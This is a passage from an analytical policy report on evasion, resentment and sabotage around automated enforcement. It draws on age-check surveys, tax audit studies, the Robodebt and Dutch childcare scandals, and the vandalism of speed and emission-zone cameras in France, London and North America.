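BMG Research found that 39 per cent of children had got around an age check at some point. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports only 5 per cent from an Ofcom survey. The ages differ slightly (8 to 17 in Ofcom's survey), but much of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted as a check. BMG Research counted tick boxes and requests for a date of birth, and most of the evasion it found seems to have involved these. Only 10 per cent of children had got past a check by changing their apparent location.

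Avoiding checks was more common. In the same survey, 37 per cent of children had deliberately chosen a site, app or game because it had no check, and 34 per cent because its check would be easy to get around. The questions covered everything children had done online, not only pornography or the period since July 2025, so the answers don't measure the effect of the new law. But they suggest that a forecast based only on evasion tools would miss the more common response.

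#### Following children's devices

Ofcom also recorded what a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds did on their devices between October 2025 and March 2026, to avoid relying on children's memories. In a 28-day period, 8 per cent visited a pornography site. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and 87 per cent of all visits lasted under 30 seconds. Ofcom concludes that checks often deter children, though a short visit could also mean a child arrived by accident.

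The other half, about 4 per cent of the panel, reached sites that showed pornography without a check. Five children had visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one before the rule. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from using Pornhub alone to visiting 25 sites, apparently looking for one that would let him in. These records show children moving to other sites, but five children are too few to estimate how common this is.

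Users could easily switch to sites without age checks because enforcement had gaps. In June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites checked ages and 10 blocked British visitors, which left 26 open to anyone. About 90 per cent of high-traffic sites had checks, compared with a quarter or less of low-traffic ones. Since January, the number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen because sites without them have become more popular. A site that obeys the law therefore loses visitors and advertising income to one that doesn't, which gives smaller sites a reason to wait until the regulator reaches them.

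### Searches in American states

US states have passed age-check laws for pornography since 2023. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active laws in January 2026. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025 by six votes to three.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to study the effects of state age-verification laws, which they could do because the laws took effect at different times. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that didn't and whose earlier searches had followed a similar pattern. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, which was complying, were 51 per cent lower than expected. Searches for XVideos, a large site that wasn't complying, were 48.1 per cent higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6 per cent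 higher.

The first two changes are percentages of different starting points, so their similar size doesn't mean that nearly everybody who left Pornhub went to XVideos. If Pornhub began with 100 searches and XVideos with 50, Pornhub would lose 51 and XVideos would gain only 24. The other people who left Pornhub might have stopped watching, gone to sites the study didn't track, or hidden their location.

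By February 2026, Pornhub's owner had complied by blocking the site in 23 states rather than checking ages there, according to news coverage cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026). Even adults willing to show identification couldn't use the site in those states. The fall in searches may therefore reflect how people respond to a site closing more than how they respond to an age check. People who already know a site's address may also not search for it at all.

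### The trade in verified accounts

Many services check a user's age once and attach the result to the account. This spares honest users repeated checks but makes verified accounts worth selling. In January 2026, *Wired* reported that eBay sellers were offering age-verified accounts for Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, for as little as $4. Some were verified as belonging to children as young as nine. Roblox uses age estimates to limit who can chat with whom, so an adult the check was meant to keep away from children could buy a child's account and pose as a child.

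There is no good estimate of the size of this trade. eSafety's list of reasons for keeping an account did not include buying one. Sellers also compete with free help, since about one in nine of the Australian children who kept accounts had a parent's help. Demand for bought accounts will probably stay low while false birthdays and unchecked sites work, and rise if platforms close those routes.

Repeating the face check would make a sold account less useful, and the same should be true of rented delivery accounts. But everyone else would also have to show their face more often, including the adults who disliked doing it once.

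### What governments are doing about evasion

Ofcom is asking more companies to help with enforcement. Google and Microsoft's Bing have agreed to look for ways to make pornography sites without age checks harder to find, since 62 per cent of the children in the device study who visited pornography sites had reached one directly from a search engine at least once. Ofcom is also considering a role for app stores. Britain plans its own social media ban for under-16s, expected in spring 2027, so the weaknesses found in Australia will soon matter there too.

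Restricting VPNs is more controversial. TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act* reported that in late 2025 Ofcom was still gathering evidence on whether to act. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that lawmakers in some places are discussing bans, although employees commonly use VPNs to connect to their company's network. Restrictions would also affect the many children and parents who use VPNs for privacy. Someone who accepts age checks might well object to losing a tool they use for work.

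The British surveys suggest trying other measures before restricting VPNs. Children were more than three times as likely to have chosen a site because it had no age check as to have changed their location to get past one. Extending checks to the remaining sites would make unchecked sites harder to find without taking VPNs away from anyone, although some of those children would then start using a VPN.

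## How resented enforcement erodes trust and obedience to other rules

People who resent a rule may break or avoid it, and their resentment would do wider damage if it also made them less willing to obey other rules. For example, a driver wrongly fined by a traffic camera might declare less income to the tax office. An effect of experience with one rule on obedience to others is called a *spillover*. In the model of individual choice, a harmful spillover lowers *m*, the felt obligation to obey, for other rules, which the original enforcer may have nothing to do with. This reduction would matter most where detection is weak.

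Enforcement could erode trust and obedience to other rules in two ways. An authority can punish conduct that people think is acceptable, such as driving slightly above a speed limit they consider too low. It can also punish people who did nothing wrong, such as a passenger whose seatbelt a camera failed to detect.

### Punishing conduct that people approve of

Raihan Alam and Tage Rai tested the first possibility in the five experiments of *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025). In Experiment 1, participants read about John, who had used a megaphone at a peaceful protest in a park. The police fined him $1,000 and gave him 100 hours of community service. In one version John was protesting against government corruption, and in the other against laws that ban animal cruelty.

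Participants then rated the police force's legitimacy and said how far they would obey its orders and whether a penalty from it would improve their behaviour. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Legitimacy: act disapproved of | Legitimacy: act approved of | Stated compliance: act disapproved of | Stated compliance: act approved of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
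| 1 | 528 | 4.50 | 3.15 | 5.49 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 414 | 4.35 | 2.95 | 5.93 | 5.48 |
| 3 | 608 | 4.34 | 3.24 | 5.34 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 272, all with criminal records | 4.00 | 2.81 | 5.24 | 4.31 |
| 5 | 517 | 4.50 | 3.36 | 5.12 | 4.60 |

Participants in Experiment 2 answered questions about one new rule, which closed the park at night and carried a $100 penalty, so both groups had the same rule in mind. The gap in stated compliance was smaller (0.45 points) but still there. In Experiment 5, John handed out leaflets without a permit, either against littering or in favour of the freedom to litter. This removed any hint of government corruption, which might have made the police look bad in the earlier experiments.

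Experiments 3 to 5 also varied the reputation of the police. Some participants read that people respected the force for its transparency and fairness, while others read that people often criticized it for corruption and bias. The better reputation raised legitimacy by 0.6 to 0.8 points but had no significant effect on stated compliance in any of the three.

In Experiment 3, each extra point of legitimacy was associated with 0.50 points more compliance. The better reputation raised legitimacy by 0.62 points, so if legitimacy drives compliance, compliance should have risen by about 0.3 points, but it barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with procedural justice theory and with Alam and Rai's own explanation that punishing an approved act reduces compliance by reducing legitimacy. Sympathy for John may have led participants both to rate the police as less legitimate and to feel less inclined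 to obey them, without one reaction causing the other.

The experiments had no neutral group, so part of each gap could come from people warming to a force that punishes someone they dislike. Participants also knew almost nothing else about the police in the story, unlike people judging a real force. Alam and Rai acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do, and that the stories changed participants' views of John's act more than their views of the force's fairness.

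### Moral conviction and measured conduct

Other psychologists had already found that strong moral convictions limit the effect of fair procedures. In a national survey experiment that Alam and Rai describe, Americans imagined the Supreme Court either upholding or overturning legal abortion. Giving people a voice in the process made the decision seem more legitimate only to those without strong moral convictions on the issue. People with strong convictions judged the court mainly by whether it reached the result they believed in.

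In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) tested whether reading about a trial affected how students behaved afterward. The students read about a doctor tried for an unlawful late abortion. The researchers varied the verdict and whether the trial was fair, and they used an earlier questionnaire to identify students who supported abortion rights as a matter of moral conviction. At the end, the students were supposed to put their borrowed pens in a box. The researchers had numbered the pens in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could tell who had kept one.

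After a guilty verdict, 25 per cent of the students with a pro-choice conviction kept the pen, compared with 4 per cent of the others. After an acquittal, none of the pro-choice students kept it, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The fairness of the trial had no significant effect, although the students had noticed whether it was fair.

These percentages are based on so few pens that two or three absent-minded students could have changed the result. The published percentages and test statistics fit counts of three students out of 12 and one out of 28 after a conviction, and none out of 28 and seven out of 47 after an acquittal.

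Mullen and Nadler's second study measured cheating. Online participants wrote about someone else's immoral act, a frustrating experience or a typical Tuesday, then tossed a coin that could earn them up to $2 if it landed on tails. In the three groups, respectively, 76.0, 63.2 and 60.5 per cent reported tails. Mullen and Nadler concluded that remembering an immoral act increased cheating, because only the first group's figure differed significantly from 50 per cent. But they didn't test the groups against one another, and with only about 25 people in the first group, a gap of 13 to 16 points could easily be chance.

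In earlier work, Janice Nadler tested whether an unjust law makes people more willing to break unrelated ones. In the first experiment in Nadler, *Flouting the Law* (2005), 98 students read newspaper stories that made three laws seem either just or unjust, including one that allowed landlords to search tenants' homes without a warrant. The students then took part in what they thought was a separate study, where they estimated how likely they were to commit eight common offences. Those whose stories made the laws seem unjust gave estimates about 0.4 standard deviations higher overall. The difference for speeding was not significant, perhaps because almost everyone expected to speed.

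The other two experiments used mock verdicts, which are closer to actual behavior but had no consequences for participants. Participants read about a young man who had walked away while his friend attacked a child, and learned either that he had gone to prison for a year or that he had escaped punishment. They then acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping trolley and faced life in prison under a "three strikes" law. The judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so Nadler counted "not guilty" as disobedience.

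Among 228 students, the first story made no overall difference. Among 149 adults recruited online, the acquittal rate was 39 per cent for those who read that the young man had escaped punishment, 16 per cent for those who read that he had gone to prison, and 24 per cent for those who did not read about him. The adult result supports Nadler's thesis, but the acquittals may not show disrespect for law, because someone who has just read about one injustice may be less willing to take part in another.

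Only the two experiments by Mullen and Nadler recorded real conduct, and neither involved breaking a law. Together, the experiments are reason to take spillover seriously, but they can't show how large it is. There is better evidence that procedural justice has less effect when people have a moral conviction about the outcome. Few drivers have moral convictions about speed limits, but platform users may have them about a political post, and explaining why the platform removed it may then do little to persuade them.

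### Tax audits of people who seem honest

Evidence on the second route comes mainly from tax offices, which can see what people report in later years. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) compared 2,453 self-employed Americans who had been audited with similar people who had not.

| Result of the audit | Reported income one year later | Reported income three years later |
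|---|---|---|
| Auditor recommended more tax | 64% higher | 44% higher |
| Auditor recommended no extra tax | 15% lower | 21% lower |

These changes are relative to the matched taxpayers. In the journal version by Beer and colleagues, the average effect of all audits after one year is about 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the working paper, so the figures for each group may have changed too.

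The second row may reflect honest people retaliating against the tax office for suspecting them, but auditors miss some evasion, so the people they cleared also included successful cheats. A cheat who passes an audit learns that cheating is safer than it seemed. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (2020), a study of random audits in Norway, calls this an "approval effect". In the model, a resentful honest taxpayer has a lower *m*, while a cheat who passes an audit has a lower estimate of *p*, the chance of a penalty. Both report less income, so researchers can't distinguish them using tax records alone.

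The abstract of an Italian study, *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, reports that audits produced a lasting rise in reported income, except when the authority assessed no additional income. The lack of a rise is a milder result than the fall in the American data.

Postal audits resemble automated enforcement more closely than face-to-face audits do, since the taxpayer receives a notice and may never speak to anyone. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans. Face-to-face audits raised the tax that people later reported by 21 to 42 per cent, depending on the audit's timing. Postal audits lowered it by 3 per cent in the first year and 6 per cent in the second if they began before the next year's return was due, but raised it by 26 per cent if they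 began later. If impersonal treatment had caused the fall, the later postal audits should have lowered reported tax too. Beer and colleagues ruled out differences in the tax issues examined and suspect a psychological cause, which they could not identify.

### Experiments with wrongful and biased audits

*When the agency wants too much* (Lancee, Rossel and Kasper, 2023) reports an experiment in which 501 British participants declared income in 18 rounds of a tax game. Because it was an experiment, the researchers knew who was honest. The tax rate was 25 per cent, the chance of an audit was 40 per cent, and the fine was twice the tax that the agency believed a player had evaded. In some rounds the agency could overestimate a player's income, so even a player who declared everything might be fined.

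After a wrongful audit, players declared at least 7 percentage points less of their income in the next round than players who had a fair audit or none. The size of the fine made no difference, which suggests that they weren't just trying to recover the money. The drop came from players who were already inclined to cheat. Those who were honest in most rounds hardly reacted to audits, so the experiment provides little evidence that a wrongful penalty makes honest people cheat.

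The mere risk of a wrongful audit had the opposite effect and raised compliance by 3 to 4 points. This fits the earlier calculation of false penalties, in which overestimating an income of 25,000 by a tenth added 1,250 to the fine whether the player had declared all of it or none. Cautious players may therefore declare more to limit their worst possible loss.

Wrongful audits followed only a tenth of decisions, so a 7-point drop among those players lowers average compliance in the next round by about 0.7 points, much less than the risk raised it. An agency that looked only at total revenue could conclude that its errors were harmless.

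Both effects concern the same tax, so they are not strictly spillovers. Columbus, Feld and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioural Responses to Unfair Institutions*, came closer to testing for a spillover. Their 1,038 participants played a game in groups of six that required each player to give at least half of their points to a common fund. In one version, players labelled red had a 30 per cent chance of being checked and players labelled blue had a 10 per cent chance. In a fairer version, everyone had a 20 per cent chance. They then played a separate game that measured trust and had no enforcement.

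Columbus and colleagues found that biased checks produced less compliance with the rule than fair checks did, but they found no evidence that bias undermined cooperation, social norms or trust in other people. Players had received their colours at random a few minutes earlier, and the checks produced no false accusations. Real groups with a history of unequal treatment could react more strongly.

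People can also lose respect for a rule because of what happened to somebody else. In a 1988 telephone survey that Nadler describes, some Americans said that a friend, neighbour or colleague had paid more tax than they owed after contact with the tax office. These respondents thought the tax laws less fair than other respondents did, and were more inclined to cheat in future. The intention to cheat could also come first, since people who plan to cheat have a reason to believe such stories.

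### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme whose name Perth's Seatbelt Advocacy Group used against AI cameras, ran from the mid-2010s until 2019. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. When recipients didn't supply other evidence, the software divided the total evenly across the period and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

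Suppose someone earned 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of 26,000 averages 1,000 over 26 fortnights. The software would count 1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, although the person had correctly reported earning nothing. To disprove the debt, recipients often had to find payslips several years old.

This error occurred at the deciding step and did not depend on AI. The comparison was a proper way to identify cases to investigate, but the scheme treated an average as proof of debt. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some had been overpaid benefits, but averaging could not show who or by how much.

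The government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal, and that officials had gone ahead despite legal warnings. Witnesses described severe distress and a lasting fear of dealing with the welfare agency. Their testimony is strong evidence that they were harmed and lost trust, but the commission did not measure whether recipients later became more likely to break tax, traffic or other laws.

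### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs. For years it pursued thousands of parents as suspected fraudsters, often over minor mistakes. It commonly reclaimed a whole year's benefit when parents failed to document a small part of their costs. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not prove a payment of €500 might owe the full €12,000.

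A risk model scored applications, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials investigated those with high scores. Columbus and colleagues note that the Dutch Data Protection Authority called this targeting discriminatory in 2020. People, not the model, made the decisions that ruined families, under a strict reading of the law that the courts upheld for years. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the parents it still selected would have faced the same demands.

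A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. The inquiry examined how the injustice had happened and who was responsible but, like the Australian commission, did not test whether the victims became less likely to obey other laws.

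The scandal involved both routes to spillover. Some parents had done nothing wrong, and others had made a mistake that few people would think deserved such a penalty.

### Did the scandals reduce compliance?

National surveys are a poor way to tell whether resented enforcement erodes trust, because other events also affect the results. Australians' trust in their federal government rose sharply in 2020, the year the government promised Robodebt refunds, probably because of its early response to the pandemic. Trust in the Dutch parliament also rose early in the pandemic, then fell steeply over the next two years. The childcare benefits scandal may have contributed to that fall, but those years also brought lockdowns, record-long coalition talks and soaring energy prices.

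Even a large spillover among Robodebt's victims would barely change national compliance figures. Suppose the scheme lowered 400,000 people's belief in the legitimacy of the authorities by one standard deviation. If the link of 0.22 between legitimacy and compliance in Walters and Bolger's pooled studies is causal, these people's compliance with a rule that half of them had obeyed would fall from 50 per cent to about 41 per cent. They make up about 2 per cent of Australian adults, so national compliance with that rule would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. A larger national effect would require people who only read about the scandal to react as well.

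Victims may also avoid the agency without breaking any other rule. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, studied postal audits of people claiming a US tax credit that supplements low wages. Many lost the credit because they did not reply or sent too little evidence. In later years, they were less likely than similar taxpayers to claim the credit or file a tax return.

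Some of these people may have learned that they weren't entitled to the credit, while others may have given up money they were owed. Not filing a required return is a violation, but not claiming a benefit breaks no rule. An agency that counted only false claims would record both responses as an improvement. The children these taxpayers had claimed were also more likely to appear on someone else's return, so some of the claims had just moved to other people's returns.

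Better evidence could come from the records of Robodebt's victims. The agency did not send every notice at once, so researchers could compare people who received one early with similar people whose notices came later or never came because the scheme ended. If the early group went on to commit more traffic offences or file less accurate tax returns, that would be a spillover to other rules. If they only claimed fewer benefits, avoidance would be the better explanation. Money troubles would still complicate the comparison, because someone repaying a false debt may be unable to pay a parking fine.

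### Can appeals and compensation restore compliance?

In the model, a quick and certain refund removes most of the cost of a false penalty, so obeying the rule becomes worthwhile again. But the refund doesn't necessarily restore the victim's sense of duty, *m*. That may depend on whether the victim concludes that the system corrects its mistakes or that it admits them only under pressure.

The Italian audit study is rare in showing how people behave after an authority corrects itself. In the cases without additional income, the agency had first claimed more tax, then recognised its mistake and cancelled the claim. These taxpayers did not later report more income, so the cancellation did not create extra goodwill, but there is no sign of lasting retaliation in the published summary either. A cancelled claim is also a much smaller grievance than a debt that someone has spent years repaying.

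The two scandals can't show how redress affects compliance, because redress came late and wasn't randomly assigned. Australia refunded many debts without requiring an application, and later agreed to further compensation through a class action. Dutch parents had to apply, and many waited years for a final decision, although the government promised recognised victims at least €30,000. Comparing compliance in the two groups would confuse the effect of redress with differences in the original harm, the delay and the country.

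Appeals also reach only some of the people who need them. When auditors asked self-employed Americans in the 2019 study by Beer and colleagues for more tax, only about 2 per cent challenged the decision. Beer and colleagues cite a 2018 report that 40 per cent of people audited by post never responded. Some presumably owed the money, but others may have been confused, afraid or unaware that they could object. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor guide to how many people still feel wronged.

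When one software fault affects thousands of cases, the agency usually has the records to find them all. It can cancel the penalties and pay refunds without waiting for appeals, which would at least reach the people who have stopped opening its letters.

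## Sabotage, contestation and political repeal

People who attack enforcement equipment probably have a motive other than avoiding fines, such as revenge, the approval of others who feel the same, or ending the scheme. Someone who saws down a camera takes all the legal risk but shares the benefit with every driver who passes, whereas a driver who buys a ghost plate gets the whole benefit.

Roadside cameras are easy to sabotage because they are visible, fixed and mostly unguarded, whereas a user who resents a platform's filter has nothing physical to attack. Attackers also need a grievance that other people share, or nobody will approve of the damage. Suspicion that a scheme exists to raise money or to watch people helps attackers see themselves as protesters rather than a danger to other road users. The possibility of political repeal could discourage sabotage by giving opponents a legal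 alternative, but it could also encourage sabotage, because damage makes the scheme more expensive and keeps it in the news.

### French speed cameras and the Yellow Vests

On 1 July 2018 France lowered the speed limit on most two-way rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h. Vandals attacked speed cameras in two waves that year, according to a government reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Impact de la politique répressive sur la sécurité routière*. The first wave followed the January announcement of the new limit. The second began in mid-November with the Yellow Vests, a protest movement that started over fuel taxes.

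In January 2019 France's interior minister said that protesters had vandalised almost 60 per cent of the country's speed cameras, according to Mediapart's *Yellow vests knock out 60% of all speed cameras in France*. By March the minister put the figure at 75 per cent, according to The Connexion's *France speed camera damage 'cost €660m and death rise'*. Many of the damaged cameras included in these figures could be repaired.

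Some protesters believed that the cameras existed only to take money from the poor. The cameras brought in €760 million in 2019. The government said nearly 87 per cent of this went on road safety or the consequences of accidents, and €100 million went towards paying off state debt. These protesters were therefore partly right, but they exaggerated. *20 ans de radars en France* (2024) links the damage to a broader rejection of authority.

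#### What happened to speeds and deaths

*Bilan à 12 mois de la mesure d'abaissement de la vitesse maximale* (2019), by France's road safety observatory (ONISR), has the best figures. Sensors at 50 places on the affected roads recorded an average drop in car speeds of 3.9 km/h between June and September 2018. After the November attacks began, average speed rose again by about 1 km/h. Drivers kept about three-quarters of the reduction even while most of the country's cameras had some damage. They may not have known which cameras still worked, or they may have got used to driving more slowly.

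ONISR estimated in two ways how many lives the lost speed reduction had cost by June 2019:

- In the first four months of the new limit, deaths on rural roads were about 30 a month below the 2013–2017 average. In the next eight months they were only 11 a month below it. If the first rate had continued, about 150 more people would have lived.
- The rise in speed undid a quarter of the original reduction. Working from that and the lives saved so far gives a loss of about 40.

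The first estimate depends heavily on one month, October 2018, which had 61 fewer deaths than average, while September had three more. Without October, the same method gives a loss of about 60. Neither estimate compares roads that lost their cameras with roads that kept them, so drivers could have sped up for other reasons, such as growing used to the new limit.

President Macron blamed the damage to cameras for a 17 per cent rise in road deaths in February 2019 compared with a year earlier. But February 2018 had been unusually safe on rural roads outside the motorways, with 121 deaths against an average of 144, and the 143 deaths on those roads in February 2019 were almost exactly average. Deaths on other roads were well above average that month, which could reflect the missing cameras or the exceptionally sunny weather. The road safety researcher Laurent Carnis told The Connexion that the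 damage had certainly done harm, but that measuring the harm required accounting for other influences.

Alain Bruneel, an opposition member of parliament, drew the opposite conclusion, pointing out that the years with the fewest working cameras also had the fewest deaths. Over the whole of 2019, deaths fell slightly to a record low. But the lower speed limit was also in force all year, so this doesn't show that the cameras were useless.

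By 2022, damage to speed cameras had fallen to nearly its 2016 level, according to another government reply, the Assemblée nationale's *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars* (2023).

### London's emission-zone cameras

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) charges drivers of older, more polluting vehicles £12.50 a day and uses cameras to read their number plates. Mayor Sadiq Khan extended the zone to outer London in August 2023. Police recorded 987 crimes against the cameras in seven months, including 220 thefts, according to Guernsey Press (2023). They had charged three people and arrested two more, or about one person for every 200 crimes, although one person could have committed many of them.

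Opponents kept their own count on a crowd-sourced map. South West Londoner's *More than 4,500 ULEZ camera vandalisations since March 2023* reports that by spring 2024 the map showed 4,536 attacks and 636 cameras out of action, or 18 per cent of the total. In Bromley and Kingston, more than half of the cameras were out of action. The mapmakers had a reason to make the campaign look successful, but police figures would miss some attacks. Transport for London, which runs the zone, has refused to publish the repair bill.

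Meanwhile, the share of vehicles that met the emission standard rose, as the Greater London Authority's *London-wide Ultra Low Emission Zone* (2025) shows.

| Month | Vehicles meeting the standard | Vehicles below the standard on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, before the expansion | 91.6% | 170,000 |
| September 2023 | 95.3% | 93,000 |
| February 2024 | 96.2% | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | 96.7% | 71,000 |

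The authority calls the first percentage "compliance", but it measures vehicles rather than whether drivers obey the rule. A driver who pays the charge every day for an old van is following the rule but still counts as non-compliant.

Broken cameras could also distort the figures. If they hid 18 per cent of vehicles in February 2024, and those vehicles were twice as likely to be below the standard as the ones recorded, the true compliance rate would be about 95.5 per cent instead of 96.2. The distortion would have to be much larger to change the conclusion. By September 2024, outer London, where the attacks were concentrated, had reached the same rate as central London.

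Conspicuous sabotage and high compliance can coexist partly because sabotage involves fewer people. More than nine in ten vehicles already met the standard before the expansion, so most drivers had nothing to do. The others could comply by replacing their vehicle once, often with a grant, and then had no daily decision to make, though they could still resent the requirement. One activist told South West Londoner that he had retired from his trade because he would have needed a new van. He no longer risked a charge for driving to work, but he was helping to block camera repairs by standing where contractors wanted to dig.

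The same amount of vandalism should weaken a speed-camera programme much more than an emission zone. An emission zone can detect a driver at any working camera on the trip. If a driver passes five cameras and 18 per cent are broken at random, the chance that all five are broken is about one in 5,000. Even if 57 per cent are broken, as on the opponents' map of Bromley, the chance is only 6 per cent. A speed camera checks speed only where it stands, so disabling it removes enforcement there completely.

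### The American backlash in 2026

Americans have been protesting against speed cameras and licence-plate readers, and people have attacked both. Speed cameras, which are used to fine drivers, reached many places for the first time in 2026 (Rose, 2026, *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash*). Licence-plate readers record every passing vehicle and let police search the records for vehicles linked to crimes. *How Speed Cameras Are Fighting Off Vandalism (And Bullets)* (Badree, 2026) lists speed cameras that people shot, burned, taped over or painted. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Read 20 Billion License Plates A Month* reports similar damage to plate readers, some of it done with saws.

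Much of the anger concerns Flock Safety, the largest supplier of plate readers. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock since 2021 by late August, according to a count by Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance. Ninety did so in August, more than in the previous seven months combined. Their reasons included cost, data sharing between agencies, the reach of the network, and its misuse by police officers.

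Flock replied that new city contracts had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. Secure Justice had counted 165 cancellations that year, so the ratio would imply about 1,650 new contracts, equal to about a third of the roughly 5,000 communities that Flock said used its products. Flock didn't say how many customers it had gained, and it may count non-renewals differently from Secure Justice. Even so, 214 cancellations are only about 4 per cent of 5,000, so they were not a general retreat.

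Cancelling a contract with Flock doesn't always get its cameras removed. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments unplugged or took down the equipment themselves after Flock ignored requests to remove it.

#### Traffic rules and surveillance

Drivers can avoid a fine from an accurate speed camera by slowing down, but a plate reader records everyone, including drivers who obey the law. Careful drivers therefore have as much reason to object to it as reckless ones, and the objection gives neither group a reason to speed. People who object to surveillance are more likely to lobby the council, map the cameras or demand limits on the data.

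The remedies also differ. A higher speed limit would not help someone worried about police searching records of their movements, but deleting those records promptly might. In 2025 Virginia limited how long police could normally keep plate-reader data to 21 days. The following year it allowed local governments to use AI cameras at stop signs and pedestrian crossings (Hawkins, 2026, *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents*). The maker of one such system says footage stays on the camera unless the software detects a violation. If that is true, it should answer part of the surveillance objection while leaving enforcement intact.

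People may not distinguish between the two kinds of camera. An article listed in Streetsblog SF's *Automated Enforcement* argues that Flock has made traffic cameras look bad by association, and that this could lead to hundreds of deaths. That fear is plausible, but cities are still adding cameras. In October 2026, for example, Chicago was about to use them citywide against vehicles blocking bus and bike lanes.

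There is also a serious case for plate readers. Flock's chief executive says they played a role in roughly a million arrests in one year, and local officials credit them with helping to solve murders and find missing people. They were presumably necessary for far fewer of those arrests. In Oakland, police turned off stolen-car alerts because there were too many.

### Appeals and overloaded systems

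Most people who want to fight a fine do it in writing. Hawkins describes a Virginia driver who wrote to a camera company about several tickets and got three of them withdrawn. She said she understood the need for the cameras, so she was contesting the machine's decisions while accepting the rule.

One appeal can expose an error that affects thousands of people. In Melbourne in 2003, a speed camera recorded an old Datsun at 158 km/h, much faster than the car could go. The resulting investigation led the state of Victoria to refund tens of thousands of drivers. In 2024, New York's transport authority acknowledged that AI cameras on its buses had caused about 3,800 mistaken tickets, some for legally parked cars.

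Software can also apply the wrong legal rule. In 2023 Queensland admitted that it had wrongly given extra demerit points to almost 2,000 drivers whom cameras had caught committing seatbelt offences. Better image recognition would not have prevented this, because the error was in the penalties rather than the photographs.

Appeals can also overload the enforcer, because software can issue fines with little labour but a person still has to consider each objection. Suppose a camera office issues 300,000 fines a year, roughly the number of camera fines for phone use in Australia in 2022, and each appeal takes half an hour. The office would need about two full-time staff if 2 per cent of drivers appealed, and about 19 if 20 per cent did. At the higher rate, an office with staff for only 10,000 appeals a year would end the first year with a backlog of 50,000, or five years' work.

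Court hearings are more expensive. If a fine is 200 and a hearing costs the authority 600, a programme loses money once more than a third of fined drivers demand a hearing, even if they all lose and pay. Opponents of Britain's poll tax, a flat charge on nearly every adult, used similar arithmetic in 1990 when they encouraged non-payers to argue their cases in court.

Mass appeals are rare because most people would rather pay than fill in a form. Software can change that too. In 2016 the creator of DoNotPay, a chatbot that drafted objections to parking tickets, said it had overturned 160,000 of them in London and New York. US regulators later penalised the company for exaggerating what its "robot lawyer" could do, so that figure may also be exaggerated. Still, the AI systems of 2026 can write a competent appeal in seconds.

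An overloaded authority could hire more staff, let cases wait, cancel weak fines or have software answer the appeals. Letting cases wait favours drivers if they don't have to pay until their case is decided, and the authority if they do. Automating the replies would remove the backlog but also the human attention that many people want from an appeal. Issuing fewer doubtful fines would reduce the burden without delaying appeals or taking people out of the process.

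### What a community loses when cameras go

There is good evidence that speed cameras reduce crashes. A 2010 Cochrane review covered 35 studies, and all 28 that measured crashes found fewer of them after cameras were installed. Total crashes near the cameras fell by 8 to 49 per cent. Many of these studies were weak, partly because authorities put cameras where there have just been many crashes, and the number would often have fallen anyway. In 2019, Daniel Graham and colleagues tried to correct for such differences between sites in England and still estimated a reduction of about 15 per cent.

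In France, road deaths fell from 7,242 in 2002, the year before the first automatic cameras, to 3,267 in 2022. Safer cars and other policies contributed, but the state auditor, the Cour des comptes, judged the results of camera enforcement indisputable and its cost under control. Abolishing a working speed-camera programme would therefore probably lead to more crashes unless something replaced it.

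### Majority opinion or an organised minority?

In France the worst damage came while public support for the new limit was growing. In ONISR's surveys, opposition fell from 40 per cent in spring 2018 to 25 per cent in March 2019, and support rose from 30 to 40 per cent. The government still passed a law in December 2019 that let local authorities restore the 90 km/h limit, and many did so on at least some roads. Supporters outnumbered opponents in the last survey, so the law looks more like a concession to a determined minority than to the majority.

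In September 2025 vandals damaged more than a dozen of Toronto's speed cameras in one night. Two months later Ontario's government banned speed cameras, which the premier, Doug Ford, had called a "cash grab". Yet a survey by the Canadian Automobile Association had found that nearly three-quarters of Ontario drivers supported them. Researchers at a Toronto children's hospital had also found that cameras cut the share of vehicles speeding in school zones by 45 per cent.

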